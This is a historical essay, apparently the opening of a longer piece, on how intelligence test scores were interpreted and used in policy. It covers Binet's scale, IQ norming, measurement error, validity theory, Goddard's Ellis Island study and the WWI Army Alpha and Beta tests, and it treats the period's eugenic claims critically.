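# What a test measures and what policy makes of it: intelligence tests in the twentieth century and AI capability thresholds today

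## From a test score to a policy decision

An intelligence test is a set of tasks, such as defining words, repeating digits or completing patterns, which an examiner gives to many people under the same conditions to compare how well they reason. The first one that proved useful in practice appeared in Paris in 1905. Over the next hundred years, governments used scores from these and related aptitude tests to turn back immigrants, choose soldiers, sort schoolchildren and decide whether they could execute a prisoner. Tests of AI models have begun to influence policy in a similar way. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by risk.

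Psychologists have never fully agreed on what intelligence scores mean, but they share some terms for discussing the question. A test's *construct* is the quality its makers want it to measure. Intelligence is a construct because nobody can observe it directly and can see only the answers people give. *Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score, so a test is not valid or invalid in itself. The same score may be good evidence that a child will struggle with next year's arithmetic but poor evidence of how she will manage at thirty.

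### Binet's test and his warnings about it

The English scientist Francis Galton supposed that people with keener senses were more intelligent, and the American psychologist James McKeen Cattell built a programme of "mental tests" on the idea. According to Minton's (1998) introduction to Binet's first paper on the scale, Cattell and his students had found no relationship between sensory discrimination and academic grades by 1901, and most psychologists dropped the approach. Alfred Binet, a French psychologist, had argued since the 1890s for testing complex processes such as memory and comprehension instead. In 1904 the minister of public instruction appointed him to a commission on Paris schoolchildren who were falling behind. The commission wanted special classes for these children, so it needed a way to choose the pupils.

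Binet and a young physician, Théodore Simon, tried out tasks on children whom schools considered normal and on children whom schools, hospitals and asylums then called "retarded". They kept the thirty tasks that best separated the two groups. These ranged in difficulty from following a lighted match with the eyes to explaining the difference between abstract words such as boredom and weariness.

In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, Binet (1905) aimed only to establish a child's condition at the time of the test. He offered no prognosis and left open whether the child could improve. He said the scale ranked children, which was enough for the practical purpose, but did not measure intelligence as a ruler measures length. Much of the paper concerns what can go wrong during testing. Inexperienced examiners write down the bare result without watching how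 the child reached it, or talk too much and give the answer away. Parents who want free board and lodging for a child may teach the child to feign a disability.

Binet wrote in the 1905 paper that he believed he and Simon had managed to disregard schooling altogether and test natural intelligence alone. His later book, *Les idées modernes sur les enfants* (1909), is hard to reconcile with that claim. There he wrote that his standards of comparison fitted mainly the pupils of Paris primary schools. Rich children would come out a year or two ahead of them, and working-class children from Belgian districts where people spoke both French and Walloon would come out behind, above all on the language tasks. He also wrote that the test's results had no value without interpretation, unlike the printed ticket from a weighing machine in a railway station.

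The best-known passage in the book attacks "some recent philosophers" for holding that a person's intelligence is a fixed quantity. Binet called this "brutal pessimism" and offered the new special classes as proof against it. Pupils who entered three years behind in their studies were only two years behind after a year, so they had covered two years' work in one. He had a school head check their progress independently. But the gains he reported were in dictation, reading and arithmetic, not on his own scale, and he had no comparison group to support his estimate that the children would otherwise have fallen three and a half years behind. The figures are decent evidence that the classes taught children more. It takes a further inference to conclude that the children had also become more intelligent. Binet made it easily because he thought of intelligence as many small functions (attention,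 memory, judgement) working together, each of which could be trained.

### Mental age, IQ and norms

In 1908 Binet and Simon rearranged the tasks by age. They assigned a task to the six-year level if at least 75 per cent of six-year-olds passed it. A six-year-old who did as well as the average eight-year-old had a "mental level" of eight. American testers translated this as *mental age*, which in Minton's view implied an ordered course of development that Binet had not intended.

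The *intelligence quotient*, or IQ, was originally mental age divided by actual age, times 100. A ten-year-old who performs like an average eight-year-old has an IQ of 80. But the same two-year lag means an IQ of 60 at age five and 83 at age twelve. The formula doesn't work for adults, because performance on these tests stops rising in adolescence while actual age keeps increasing. A forty-year-old with a mental age of fourteen would have an IQ of 35.

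Testers therefore gave up the division but kept the name. They now give the test to a reference group, the *norm group*, and convert raw scores to a scale on which that group averages 100 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15, a process called *norming*. About 95 per cent of people then score between 70 and 130, according to *Intelligence* (Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues, 1996), the report of an American Psychological Association task force on what psychologists knew about the tests. An IQ is thus a position relative to other people, and the same answers produce a different IQ when the norm group is different. For example, a rich ten-year-old who scored two years ahead of Binet's Paris norms would have had an IQ of 120 by the old formula, but might have been about average among other rich children.

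### Measurement error and cut scores

Nobody scores exactly the same every time. Binet's explanation was that a child's attention comes and goes from minute to minute, and he thought it absurd to judge a child on a handful of tasks. The standard theory of test scores starts from a thought experiment in which a person takes a great many equivalent tests. The average of all those results is the person's typical score (textbooks call it the "true score", though it is only an average and may still reflect the wrong construct). Any one observed score is the typical score plus an error. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from differences between people's typical scores. It runs from 0 to 1. The *standard error of measurement*, the usual size of the gap between observed and typical score, follows from it:

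standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

An imaginary school district offers a special class to children with an IQ of 70 or below. The 70 is a *cut score*, a score at which a decision changes. A girl scores 72 on a test with a reliability of 0.96, which is high. The standard error is 15 × √0.04, or 3 points, so a 95 per cent range around her score runs from about 66 to 78. The district turns her away, although her typical score may well be 70 or below.

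How likely that is depends on what else the district knows. If it assumes beforehand that all typical scores near 72 are equally probable, and that errors follow a bell curve, the chance that hers is 70 or lower is about 25 per cent. But very low scores are rare in the norm group, so a score of 72 more often comes from a child whose typical score is 74 than from one whose typical score is 70. Allowing for this raises the best estimate of her typical score to 100 − 0.96 × 28, or 73.1, and cuts the chance to about 14 per cent. If a teacher referred her because she was already failing, however, the sensible comparison is with other referred children, whose average is much lower than 100, and the chance goes back up.

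The district could test her again or look at other evidence. It could also raise the cut score to 75, which would bring in more of the children whose typical score is under 70 but would more than double the share of the norm group that qualifies, from 2.3 to 4.8 per cent. Whether that is a good trade depends on how the class affects children who don't need it, and that effect has nothing to do with the test's properties.

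Binet had a rough cut score of his own. He regarded a lag of two years on the scale as a very serious presumption of backwardness, though a presumption leaves room for other evidence. In 1908 he examined thirteen children suspected of backwardness and found lags of one to five years. Four of the children were only one year behind, so the two-year rule alone would have missed them.

### The chain of inference

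A boy who scores 55 in the same district is safely under the line, and measurement error hardly matters for him. The decision to move him still rests on a series of further inferences. The validity theorist Michael Kane, whose argument-based approach took shape around the turn of the century, proposes writing such a series out in full, from the observed performance to the decision, and then asking of each step whether evidence supports it. For most of the uses that governments have made of tests the series runs as follows:

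observed score → typical score → construct → behaviour outside the test → decision

Repeated testing and reliability studies support the inference from an observed score to a typical score, but not the inference from there to the construct. The boy might get 55 every time because he reasons poorly, or because he is hard of hearing or new to the language. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, give the example of a mathematics test on which many students go wrong by misreading the questions. Anyone who watches them work will interpret a low score differently. Familiarity with the materials also affects scores. In an experiment that Neisser and colleagues describe, Zambian and English children reproduced patterns in wire, with pencil and paper, and in clay. The Zambian children did better in wire, the English children did better on paper, and the groups did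 equally well in clay. An examiner who used only pencil and paper would have concluded that the English children were better at reproducing patterns.

If the boy does reason poorly for his age, *criterion studies* are needed to show what that means for his life outside the testing room. These studies compare scores with the performance they are supposed to predict. Researchers usually summarize the result as a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 whose square gives the share of variation in one measure that the other predicts, so a correlation of 0.50 accounts for a quarter of it. Neisser and colleagues report that even critics of IQ accept that scores predict school achievement rather well. But scores do not necessarily predict performance on other tasks that seem to require thinking. Skill among expert racetrack bettors was unrelated to IQ, even though the best of them weighed as many as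 seven interacting variables. Brazilian street children who had failed mathematics at school did the arithmetic their trading required.

A criterion study may show that the boy will struggle in an ordinary class. Before placing him in the special class, the district also has to know that he would do better there, which requires comparing similar children taught in each. Binet's before-and-after figures were a first attempt at this kind of evidence, and most later users of his test had nothing as good.

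Strong evidence for one step cannot make up for missing evidence at another. This is easy to forget when the evidence for reliability is a precise number and the evidence about the special class is somebody's impression. Salaudeen and colleagues give the general rule that a claim needs more evidence the further it is from what the tester measured.

### What the tests measure

The step from score to construct has caused most of the theoretical trouble. The English psychologist Charles Spearman offered an answer in 1904, a year before Binet's scale appeared. Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, started from correlations between quite different abilities. Since measurement error makes two measures agree less closely than the things they measure, he corrected for it by dividing the observed correlation between two kinds of measure by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. At a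 village school he had three gradings of the children's intelligence and three tests of their senses, in light, weight and pitch. The gradings correlated with the sensory tests by 0.38 on average, with each other by 0.55, and the sensory tests with each other by 0.25:

0.38 ÷ √(0.55 × 0.25) ≈ 1.02

A true correlation cannot exceed 1, and after averaging this estimate with others, Spearman put the correlation at 1.00. He concluded that what the three intelligence gradings had in common was also what the three sensory tests had in common. At a boys' preparatory school, he found that marks in classics, French, English and mathematics, along with pitch discrimination and musical talent, all correlated positively and in a strikingly regular order. He inferred that one fundamental function, "or group of functions", runs through all intellectual activity. This is the *general factor*, or *g*. He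 left its psychological nature for later, but he already thought it could give public examinations a rational basis at last, once psychologists knew how well each examination measured general intelligence and how much of it each post required.

The village school supplied only twenty-four children and the preparatory school twenty-two, and the result depends heavily on the correction. If the sensory tests had correlated with one another at 0.35 instead of 0.25, a small difference in so small a group, the corrected figure would have been 0.87, too low to support the identity. The broader observation, that people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, has held up much better. Its explanation is still disputed. Neisser and colleagues list as candidates a mental energy (Spearman's own later view), a capacity for abstract reasoning, the speed of the nervous system, and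 a statistical regularity with no single cause. The difference matters considerably for policy. If *g* is one real capacity, an official has some reason to expect a score to carry over from school to army to workplace, but if it is only a regularity among test results, each new use needs its own criterion study.

Edwin Boring, an American psychologist who had worked on the US Army's wartime tests, wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) that "intelligence is what the tests test." He meant this as a deliberately narrow starting point, to hold until further observation justified a wider definition, though people often quote it as a joke at psychology's expense. He complained that terms such as "mental age" led psychologists and the public to mistake one capacity for the whole mind. He pointed to Army surgeons who had scored low but had the knowledge and skill their work required,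 which the tests had not measured.

An operational definition of this sort identifies a quality with the procedure for measuring it, which makes the step from score to construct true by definition. But if intelligence is just whatever the test measures, we can conclude nothing from it about schooling or soldiering until somebody has measured the connection. Boring accepted this, though he did not keep entirely to his own definition. In the same article, he likens intelligence to power in physics and describes it as largely predetermined by the age of five.

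By the 1950s many psychologists wanted to talk about qualities such as anxiety, which they could not adequately define by a procedure or by any single outside measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl had served on the committee that introduced the term *construct validity*, which refers to whether scores reflect the intended construct and not something else. They held that a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws connecting it to other constructs and to observable things. To validate a test, an investigator derives predictions from the network and checks them. If a test measures proneness to anxiety, scores should rise with other signs of tension, differ between patient groups in the expected order, and show little relation to social class.

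A test's validity is a matter of degree. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of creativity, defined as something independent of knowledge. If it correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetical knowledge, then at least 16 per cent of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity. If it correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that plainly calls for some creativity, then about 36 per cent reflects creativity. The share that reflects creativity therefore lies between 36 and 84 per cent, which is a wide range for anyone who has to set a cut score, though more studies would narrow it.

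Cronbach and Meehl also used Binet's scale to show how psychologists can come to trust a test over the evidence that first justified it. Psychologists valued the scale at first because it agreed with teachers' judgements. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers called him stupid, psychologists believed the test and looked for what had misled the teachers. Cronbach and Meehl thought this was legitimate and compared it to the way the thermometer replaced touch as the standard for judging heat. The comparison is somewhat too favourable to the test, because physicists had a theory of heat that explained why mercury expands, while psychologists had no agreed theory of why some children answer more questions. If teachers' opinions no longer count against a test, psychologists need other evidence to check it.

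Cronbach and Meehl argued that validation can be public only if the people using a construct accept substantially the same network around it. If one person counts only physical assault as aggression and another includes suppressed hostility, the evidence that persuades one that a test measures aggression will persuade the other that it does not. A legislature and a psychologist can likewise mean different things by "intelligence" without noticing.

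### Whether consequences are part of validity

None of these positions deals directly with what a test does to people once an institution adopts it. Samuel Messick, a researcher at Educational Testing Service, the American testing organisation, took that up in the 1970s. *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment* (Messick, 1979) separated the scientific question of whether a test adequately measures a characteristic, which psychometric evidence answers, from the ethical question of whether a proposed use is appropriate, which depends on the likely social consequences. *Meaning and Values in Test Validation* (Messick, 1988) brought the two together by calling for a single concept of validity covering content, criteria and consequences, arguing that people act on scores and attach value-laden meanings to them.

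In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (2016), Gregory Cizek argues that the word validity now covers two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and support for what people do with it, and that these call for different methods. Cizek regards merging them as a mistake that has held the field back. Professional opinion has leaned towards keeping them together. The joint standards of the American educational and psychological testing associations define validity in terms of the "proposed uses of tests", though Salaudeen and colleagues note that this view is not universal.

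Messick and Cizek disagree partly over the word "validity". If the imaginary district's test measures reasoning well and its special class teaches nothing, Messick would deny that the use is valid and Cizek would call it indefensible, but on either view the placements should stop. They differ in substance when a bad outcome gives reason to doubt the test itself. Suppose that children who speak another language at home fill the special class. The test may be picking up their command of the test's language, which is a fault in the measurement, or it may be correctly recording that the schools have taught them less. The outcome is a good reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to show which explanation is right. That favours keeping the questions of measurement and use separate, as Cizek wants, so that nobody declares a measurement inaccurate because its results are unwelcome. Messick's side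 can reply that if the definition of validity excludes a question, a test publisher can leave it out of the manual. Neither definition by itself settles whether the company that sells the test, the psychologist who gives it, or the government that sets the cut score has to produce the evidence about use.

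## Testing immigrants at Ellis Island, 1912 to 1917

Ellis Island, a federal station in New York harbour, received about seven in ten immigrants to the United States in the early twentieth century. Between 1912 and 1917, doctors and psychologists there tried out mental tests, some from Binet's scale, on immigrants whom the law might bar. The doctors decided which immigrants met Congress's criteria for exclusion. Henry Goddard, a visiting psychologist, produced the figures that people still quote.

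### The law and the line inspection

According to Birn's history of the medical inspection, *Six Seconds Per Eyelid* (1997), Congress barred "idiots" and insane people in 1891 and added mental deficiency in 1907. "Feeble-mindedness" was the hardest category to apply. Officers with experience of Ellis Island wrote the US Public Health Service's *Manual of the mental examination of aliens* (1918) for beginners. It defines feeble-mindedness as a defect milder than idiocy or imbecility and sets no score for it. A doctor who found it signed a certificate, and the immigrant could ask a board of three immigration officials, none of them doctors, to review the case. Birn reports that the Hebrew Immigrant Aid Society got 1,944 deportation orders of all kinds overturned in 1913.

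The government wanted these examinations to predict how immigrants and their descendants would fare. Scientific American's *Challenging the Immigrant* quotes a 1915 article by Howard Knox, an assistant surgeon at the station, who wrote that the aim was to find immigrants who might become a burden to the state or have children who would need prisons or asylums. The manual likewise warned that one "mental defective" could found a line of paupers and criminals. A certificate therefore depended on inferring, from a few days' behaviour on the island, how an immigrant would live for decades in America and how descendants not yet born would turn out.

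Mullan, a surgeon in the service, described the routine in *Mental Examination of Immigrants* (1917). Steerage passengers walked in line past two doctors. The first glanced over each person's scalp, face, neck, hands, gait and general condition, and often asked them to do a simple sum. If he suspected a mental defect, he chalked an X on the right shoulder of the person's coat, and if he saw definite signs of mental illness, he circled the X.

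The doctors adjusted their questions to what they expected of each group. They might ask a northern Italian girl who seemed to have had some schooling to add 14 and 14, then 14 and 15, but ask an illiterate man from southern Italy to add 8 and 8. This rough norming made some allowance for education, but it also relied heavily on ethnic stereotypes. Mullan would have doubted the mental balance of an Englishman who answered questions the way an Irishman did.

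About nine in a hundred immigrants went to a separate room, where a doctor had them count, add and copy a sequence of taps on cubes. He held one or two of the nine for a full examination at least a day later. Mullan illustrated the rest of the process with an imaginary group of 2,500 steerage passengers that he believed was typical. In his example, the doctors hold 40 passengers and release 24 after a first examination. After a second examination by a different doctor, six remain. Five eventually receive certificates, or one in every 500 passengers. Immigrants generally had to fail three examinations before receiving a certificate.

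Retesting reduced some of the measurement error. People arrived frightened after weeks at sea, and many did better once they had slept. E. K. Sprague, another inspector, also noticed this and worried about permanently stigmatizing someone who was merely exhausted. But the doctors re-examined only those who had failed, so the procedure protected people from a wrongful certificate without catching those who had passed by luck. That is sensible if wrongful deportation is the worse mistake. Retesting could not correct an error that recurred every time, such as a doctor's mistaken idea of what a Sicilian farm worker ought to know.

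### Performance tests and their limits

Knox and his colleagues looked for tasks that needed little language. Richardson (2011), in *Howard Andrew Knox*, describes Knox as an early proponent of nonverbal testing, largely using picture puzzles and formboards (boards with holes for blocks of different shapes). In the best-known test he invented, the examiner used a small cube to tap a row of four larger cubes in some order, and the immigrant had to repeat the sequence. Linacre (1999), in *Knox's "Cube Imitation" Test*, reports that Knox expected a four-year-old to repeat 1-2-3-4, an eight-year-old to repeat 1-3-2-4, and an eleven-year-old to repeat 1-3-4-2-3-1 within five attempts.

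In 1914 Knox reported that he had tested over 4,000 suspected defectives in eighteen months and that all but 400 had come close enough to the standard to pass. The line doctors had already picked these people out, so if Knox's judgement was right, the doctors' suspicions were wrong about nine times in ten. A low hit rate is not a serious fault in a first screen, but it does mean that a chalk mark alone was weak evidence.

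Tests that didn't use language still depended on experience. Someone who has never handled a puzzle may be slow at one simply because it is unfamiliar, like the Zambian children with pencil and paper. The manual acknowledged the general problem. It stated that a "high-grade defective" with some education could easily do tests that were beyond many normal illiterate people, so a standard made for illiterates would let defectives through, and one made for the educated would class normal people as defective. The service had studied normal arrivals to learn what to expect of them, but these were mostly illiterates and near-illiterates from eastern and north-eastern Europe. A separate standard for every region and class would have required a great many scales, and the manual expressed doubt that they would be accurate.

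They concluded that formal tests were "poor substitutes for common sense and experience", and that deportation was too serious to depend on how many years someone fell below an arbitrary age standard. Mullan, too, wrote that doctors did not certify people for failing a particular test or having a particular mental age. The doctors looked for weakness in common knowledge, memory, reasoning, learning and general reactions together. *Scientific American*'s modern summary, that the law required officials to turn away anyone who failed the tests, makes the procedure sound more mechanical than it was.

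Hardly anyone could check the doctors' common-sense judgments. According to the manual, once an immigrant passed, the doctors would never see him again unless a city or state sent him back. If they deported him, they could not learn how he would have managed. The doctors interpreted scores more carefully than the test enthusiasts did, but they had no better evidence of how immigrants would fare, which they were supposed to predict.

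### Goddard's study

Goddard directed research at the Training School in Vineland, New Jersey, an institution for "feeble-minded" children. He had brought the Binet-Simon test to the United States in 1908, according to the biographical article *Henry Herbert Goddard (1866–1957)*, and he coined the word "moron" for the mildest grade of feeble-mindedness. In 1913 members of his staff spent two and a half months at Ellis Island. He published the results only in September 1917, in the paper *Mental Tests and the Immigrant*.

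Palij (2007), a psychologist writing to a mailing list, reproduced Goddard's explanation of how his staff chose their subjects. The staff wanted to know whether people trained in work with the feeble-minded could recognize a feeble-minded immigrant by sight, so an investigator picked out 20 Italians and 19 Russians who seemed feeble-minded to her, and a colleague tested them. They also wanted to know whether mental tests could detect defective immigrants at all, and for this they chose 35 Jews, 22 Hungarians, 50 Italians and 45 Russians who appeared representative of their groups. Eight of these 152 were children under twelve, whom Goddard left out of the main analysis. The government doctors had already removed everyone they recognized as defective, and the staff passed over anyone who was obviously very bright.

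*Two Immigrants Out Of Five Feebleminded* (1917), a summary in the social reform magazine *The Survey*, came out on the same day as Goddard's paper. It reports that Goddard began with 30 people whom a psychologist had tested in their own language. By the Binet-Simon scale, three were normal, two were borderline and 25, or 83 per cent, were feeble-minded. The magazine called all 30 Russians, which is where the figure of 25 Russians out of 30 comes from. This is almost certainly a mistake, because there were 44 Russians after leaving out one child, while leaving out five children from the 35 Jews gives exactly 30. A university web page that Palij quotes also gives 83 per cent for Jews, with 87 for Russians, 80 for Hungarians and 79 for Italians.

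A random sample of 30 with this result would have been compatible with anything from about 66 to 93 per cent in the population it came from, and this sample was not random. But sampling error can't explain why all four groups came out around 80 per cent. Translation probably can't explain it either. Goddard's staff used interpreters for all but one of the groups, and he thought people had overestimated the difficulty. The manual contradicts him with first-hand accounts of interpreters who assured the examiner that all was well when they and the immigrant plainly did not understand each other. One interpreter was supposed to ask whether a woman whose body the police found in eighteen pieces could have killed herself, but instead told the immigrant that the pieces had turned up in different parts of town. Still, the group that needed no interpreter did about as badly as the rest, so most of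 the trouble must have had another cause.

The problem lay mainly in the norms. Goddard's staff tested adults from steerage with a scale of the kind that Binet had fitted to Paris schoolchildren. One question asked for definitions of common objects, and an answer had to go beyond the object's use. Sixty per cent failed because they called a table "something to eat on" or said that a horse "is to ride". A person who knows what a table is can still give that answer. *The Survey* also presented not knowing the year as a sign of feeble-mindedness, but according to the manual, immigrants from remote districts frequently did not know it, and some told Sunday from other days only by the church bell.

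Goddard found the 83 per cent figure hard to accept. He therefore built an easier scale, keeping only the questions that 75 per cent of the immigrants had passed. Binet and Simon had applied the same rule to children to assign each task to an age level. More than 40 per cent of the Jewish group still failed, and results for the other groups were similar. Goddard called the proportion startling but defended it, arguing that "it is never wise to discard a scientific result because of apparent absurdity". He thought the new standard was too lenient for future citizens.

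Goddard's adjustment went some way towards judging people against their own group, but he applied it only to the questions. For the pass mark he used "the usual definition" of feeble-mindedness. If he had put the scores on a modern IQ scale with the immigrants as the norm group, only 2 or 3 per cent of them would have fallen below 70. That figure wouldn't have shown how many were feeble-minded either, since it follows from the way the scale is built. The fall from about 80 per cent to 40 shows how much the answer depended on choices that were not guided by evidence about the immigrants' lives. The results don't settle Goddard's first question either, because a test that failed four-fifths of the people his staff considered average was bound to agree with most of an investigator's guesses about who was defective.

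Goddard next sought evidence about the immigrants' lives. Two years later the school looked for fifty of them. It found two and had news of three more, all apparently doing well. Goddard replied that such meagre results could not contradict his standard. He was right that five people prove little, especially since those who settled best may be the easiest to trace. But this was his only study that checked the test against how people lived. Without it, he had no evidence that people with low scores would be unable to manage in America, whatever the scores measured.

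### What became of the figures

*The Survey*'s headline, "Two Immigrants Out Of Five Feebleminded", left out every restriction on who the immigrants were. The article began by telling readers that if they had put a hand on a waiting immigrant at random, they would very likely have touched a feeble-minded one. Goddard had written that the study did not try to determine the percentage of feeble-minded people among immigrants in general, or even within the four groups. The magazine repeated part of this caveat near the end of the article.

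Goddard was partly responsible for the magazine's misreporting. He did not claim that his figures applied to Ellis Island immigrants as a whole, but in the passage that Palij reproduces he argued that his staff had passed over few bright people and that the figures would need only a relatively small reduction to apply generally. If anything like 40 per cent had been right, Mullan's doctors should have certified about a thousand of their 2,500 passengers, but they certified five. Goddard thought poor surroundings were a likelier cause of the defect than heredity, in which case the immigrants' children would have nothing wrong with them.

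Later accounts often leave out both the selection and the second analysis. A caption in a psychology textbook, Macmillan's *Testing Immigrants at Ellis Island*, attributes to an "expert" of the time the view that 80 per cent of "the Hungarians", 79 per cent of "the Italians" and 87 per cent of "the Russians" were feeble-minded, as if the figures described whole nations. WGBH's *it took a eugenicist to come up with moron* (2014) gives the 40 per cent figure but limits it to the people tested. The historian Birn mistakenly says that Goddard used the Stanford-Binet, a revision that came out three years after the testing. Psychologists were still arguing over the data in the 1980s. Samelson's *H. H. Goddard and the immigrants* (1982) replied to four critics about what the numbers represented.

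### Did the tests increase deportations?

The educational site New Learning Online's *Goddard on IQ* states that Goddard's tests led to the deportation of a large number of immigrants. Deportations certainly rose. Birn counts one deportation of an "idiot", "imbecile" or "moron" in 1900, 29 in 1907 and 1,077 in 1914. *The Survey* reported that deportations for feeble-mindedness were about 350 per cent above the level of the previous five years in 1913 and 570 per cent above it in 1914. It said that Goddard's experiment had helped to impress on the doctors how unintelligent the immigrants were.

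His study can't have caused much of this directly. His staff had no power to issue certificates, and the school would hardly have searched for fifty of the study's subjects two years later if their scores had got them sent home. Official immigration statistics also covered years ending in June, and if these figures did too, most of the increase for 1913 came before the study could have influenced anyone.

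Knox's testing is a more plausible cause, since it began earlier and covered thousands of people. Performance tests may have given doctors the confidence to certify mild cases they would once have let through. But the doctors were also examining people more closely. The number working the inspection line grew from two in the 1890s to eleven by 1914, and Birn notes that they marked more people with chalk for insanity and feeble-mindedness after 1913. When the war reduced arrivals, examiners had more time for each person and found a larger percentage of defectives, according to a *Journal of Heredity* item in GG Archives' *US Faces Great Eugenic Problem* (1917). This suggests that closer scrutiny mattered by itself. To separate its effect from that of the tests, we would need to know how many suspects the doctors examined each year and what share they certified with and without the tests. The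 totals alone can't show this, but they do rule out the idea that officials acted on Goddard's percentages. Even in 1914, the same item reports, officials excluded only 1,247 people as mentally defective, out of 6,537 they turned away for any mental or physical defect.

States also applied the label "feeble-minded" to people already living in the country, and *Henry Herbert Goddard (1866–1957)* describes how Goddard advocated segregating and sterilizing them. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilize Carrie Buck, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote of her family that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". A state institution had classed Buck, a young woman, as feeble-minded after giving her a mental age of nine on the Binet-Simon scale.

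## The US Army tests of 1917 to 1919 and the public argument about them

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, Robert Yerkes, the president of the American Psychological Association, proposed testing the whole Army. This required a faster method than the one used at Ellis Island, where examiners tested people one at a time. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Psychologists Go to War* (2017), Yerkes's committee spent two weeks that May developing and trying out tests for large groups. Its members included Goddard and Lewis Terman, the Stanford psychologist who had produced the Stanford-Binet. By early 1919 examiners had tested about 1.7 million men.

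### Alpha and Beta

Men who could read English took a test called Alpha, and the rest took Beta, which consisted of pictures, symbols and numerals. Carl Brigham, a Princeton psychologist who had helped develop the tests, reproduced both in *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923), which is the source for the items and time limits below.

| Alpha | Items | Time | Beta | Items | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
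| Following spoken directions | 12 | 5–25 sec each | Mazes | 5 | 2 min |
| Arithmetic problems | 20 | 5 min | Counting cubes in drawings | 16 | 2½ min |
| Practical judgment | 16 | 1½ min | Continuing patterns of X and O | 12 | 1¾ min |
| Same or opposite meaning | 40 | 1½ min | Replacing digits with symbols | 90 | 2 min |
| Scrambled sentences | 24 | 2 min | Checking pairs of numbers | 50 | 3 min |
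| Continuing number series | 20 | 3 min | Drawing the missing part of a picture | 20 | 3 min |
| Analogies | 40 | 3 min | Fitting shapes into a square | 10 | 2½ min |
| General information | 40 | 4 min | | | |

The information test drew the most criticism. A recruit had to know that Crisco was a food, that Christy Mathewson played baseball and that the Pierce Arrow car came from Buffalo. Brigham replied that the average man got fewer than 15 of the 40 items right and that a man could miss 35 per cent of Alpha and still earn the top grade. He doubted that the practical judgment test measured practical judgment at all. It was the worst part of Alpha for distinguishing officers from enlisted men, but the best for distinguishing enlisted men from residents of two institutions for the "feeble-minded". Brigham thought it worked because each question had at least one silly answer that trapped the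 "feeble-minded".

Beta's examiners gave the instructions in mime. The examiner pointed to a sample problem on a blackboard, and a silent demonstrator worked it in chalk. In the maze test, the demonstrator deliberately crossed a line at a dead end so that the examiner could shake his head and say "no-no". Orderlies then walked among the men and urged them on with a few permitted phrases, such as "Fix it" and "Hurry up".

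Most camps chose men for Beta by asking whether they could read a newspaper and write a letter home. Warne, Burton and colleagues (2019) note in *Stephen Jay Gould's Analysis of the Army Beta Test* that some camps also required some schooling, though the amount varied. Men who did very badly on Alpha were meant to take Beta next, and those who did badly on Beta to be examined individually, with either the Stanford-Binet or a set of performance tests that drew partly on Knox's work at Ellis Island. In the rush, examiners failed to retest many of these men. Between a quarter and a third of recruits took Beta.

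Examiners added up the points and converted the total to a letter. In *Debunking Intelligence Experts*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) gave the results as 4½ per cent A, 9 per cent B, 16½ per cent C+, 25 per cent C, 20 per cent C−, 15 per cent D and 10 per cent D−.

### What the Army did with the scores

*Mental Tests In Industry*, an account prepared partly for Army examiners, reports that recruits took the tests during a two-week detention period. The grades therefore reached a camp's personnel officer before anyone there knew the men well. In *Measuring the Mental Strength of an Army*, Yerkes (1918) wanted the Army to use the grades to remove "mentally defective" men, balance units, help assign recruits and find candidates for officer training.

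Few of the men tested were discharged or sent to special units. Warne and colleagues report that the Army discharged 0.50 per cent of them, sent 0.64 per cent to service organizations, which mostly did manual labour, and sent 0.61 per cent to development battalions, which tried to make men with moderate deficiencies fit for regular duty. The 0.50 per cent may include men who were only recommended for discharge, since Behavioral Scientist gives about 8,000 men, a similar share, as recommended for discharge. The psychologists referred these men to psychiatrists, and the Army discharged nobody because of a test score alone. Doctors at Ellis Island also treated a low score as a reason to examine a person further.

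For most other soldiers the grade made little difference. Some commanders used the grades to spread high and low scorers evenly across their units, and others ignored them. Warne and colleagues mention that some commanding officers were apathetic or antagonistic towards the testing. One officer at Camp Hancock in Georgia distrusted the grades because men at the back of a crowded room could not hear the instructions. A commander also learned little from the grades about most of his men, because more than 60 per cent of them fell between C− and C+. After a few weeks he could judge a soldier by his work. Even Brigham regarded intelligence as only one element in military success.

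The psychologists did compare test scores with other measures of performance. In a group of 1,375 men at officers' training camps, about nine in ten of those with an A or B received commissions, while more than half of those below C+ failed. Officers' lists of their best and poorest privates also broadly agreed with the scores. Some of this evidence may be circular, because the psychologists had sent the grades to the camps partly to help choose officers. The Army dropped the testing programme soon after the war, but it gave a medal to Walter Dill Scott, a psychologist whose separate committee had developed rating scales for selecting officers.

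### An average mental age of thirteen

After the war, Army statisticians wanted to put all the results on one scale. They used a group of 1,047 white recruits from English-speaking countries who had taken both Alpha and Beta, 653 of whom had also taken the Stanford-Binet, to work out which mental age corresponded to each Army score. Brigham compared this to changing pounds into dollars. Arnold-Forster's *Democracy and Expertise in the Lippmann-Terman Controversy* recounts that the official report put the average for the white draft at 13.08 years. Brigham's recalculation gave 13.14. The Stanford-Binet treated everyone over sixteen as sixteen, so by the old formula the average white recruit had an IQ of 13.08 ÷ 16 × 100, or about 82.

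Goddard had defined a "moron" as an adult with a mental age of up to twelve, and around half of the recruits fell at or below that level. Writers soon applied the figures to the whole country. *The Survey*, which had run the headline about two immigrants in five, published Horace English's protest, *Is America Feeble-minded?* (1922). English complained that the critic H. L. Mencken had used a misquotation to conclude that his own earlier estimates of American stupidity were too low. The white supremacist Lothrop Stoddard rounded the average mental age to fourteen and argued for government by a racially pure "Neo-Aristocracy".

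### Lippmann and Terman

Lippmann answered Stoddard in October 1922, in the first of six articles in the *New Republic*. He called the statement about the average American nonsense, because the average intelligence of a representative sample of adults cannot be lower than average adult intelligence, just as the average mile cannot be three-quarters of a mile long. He argued that if 1.7 million soldiers fell short of the Stanford-Binet's adult standard, the standard was wrong, since it was based on about 400 Californians.

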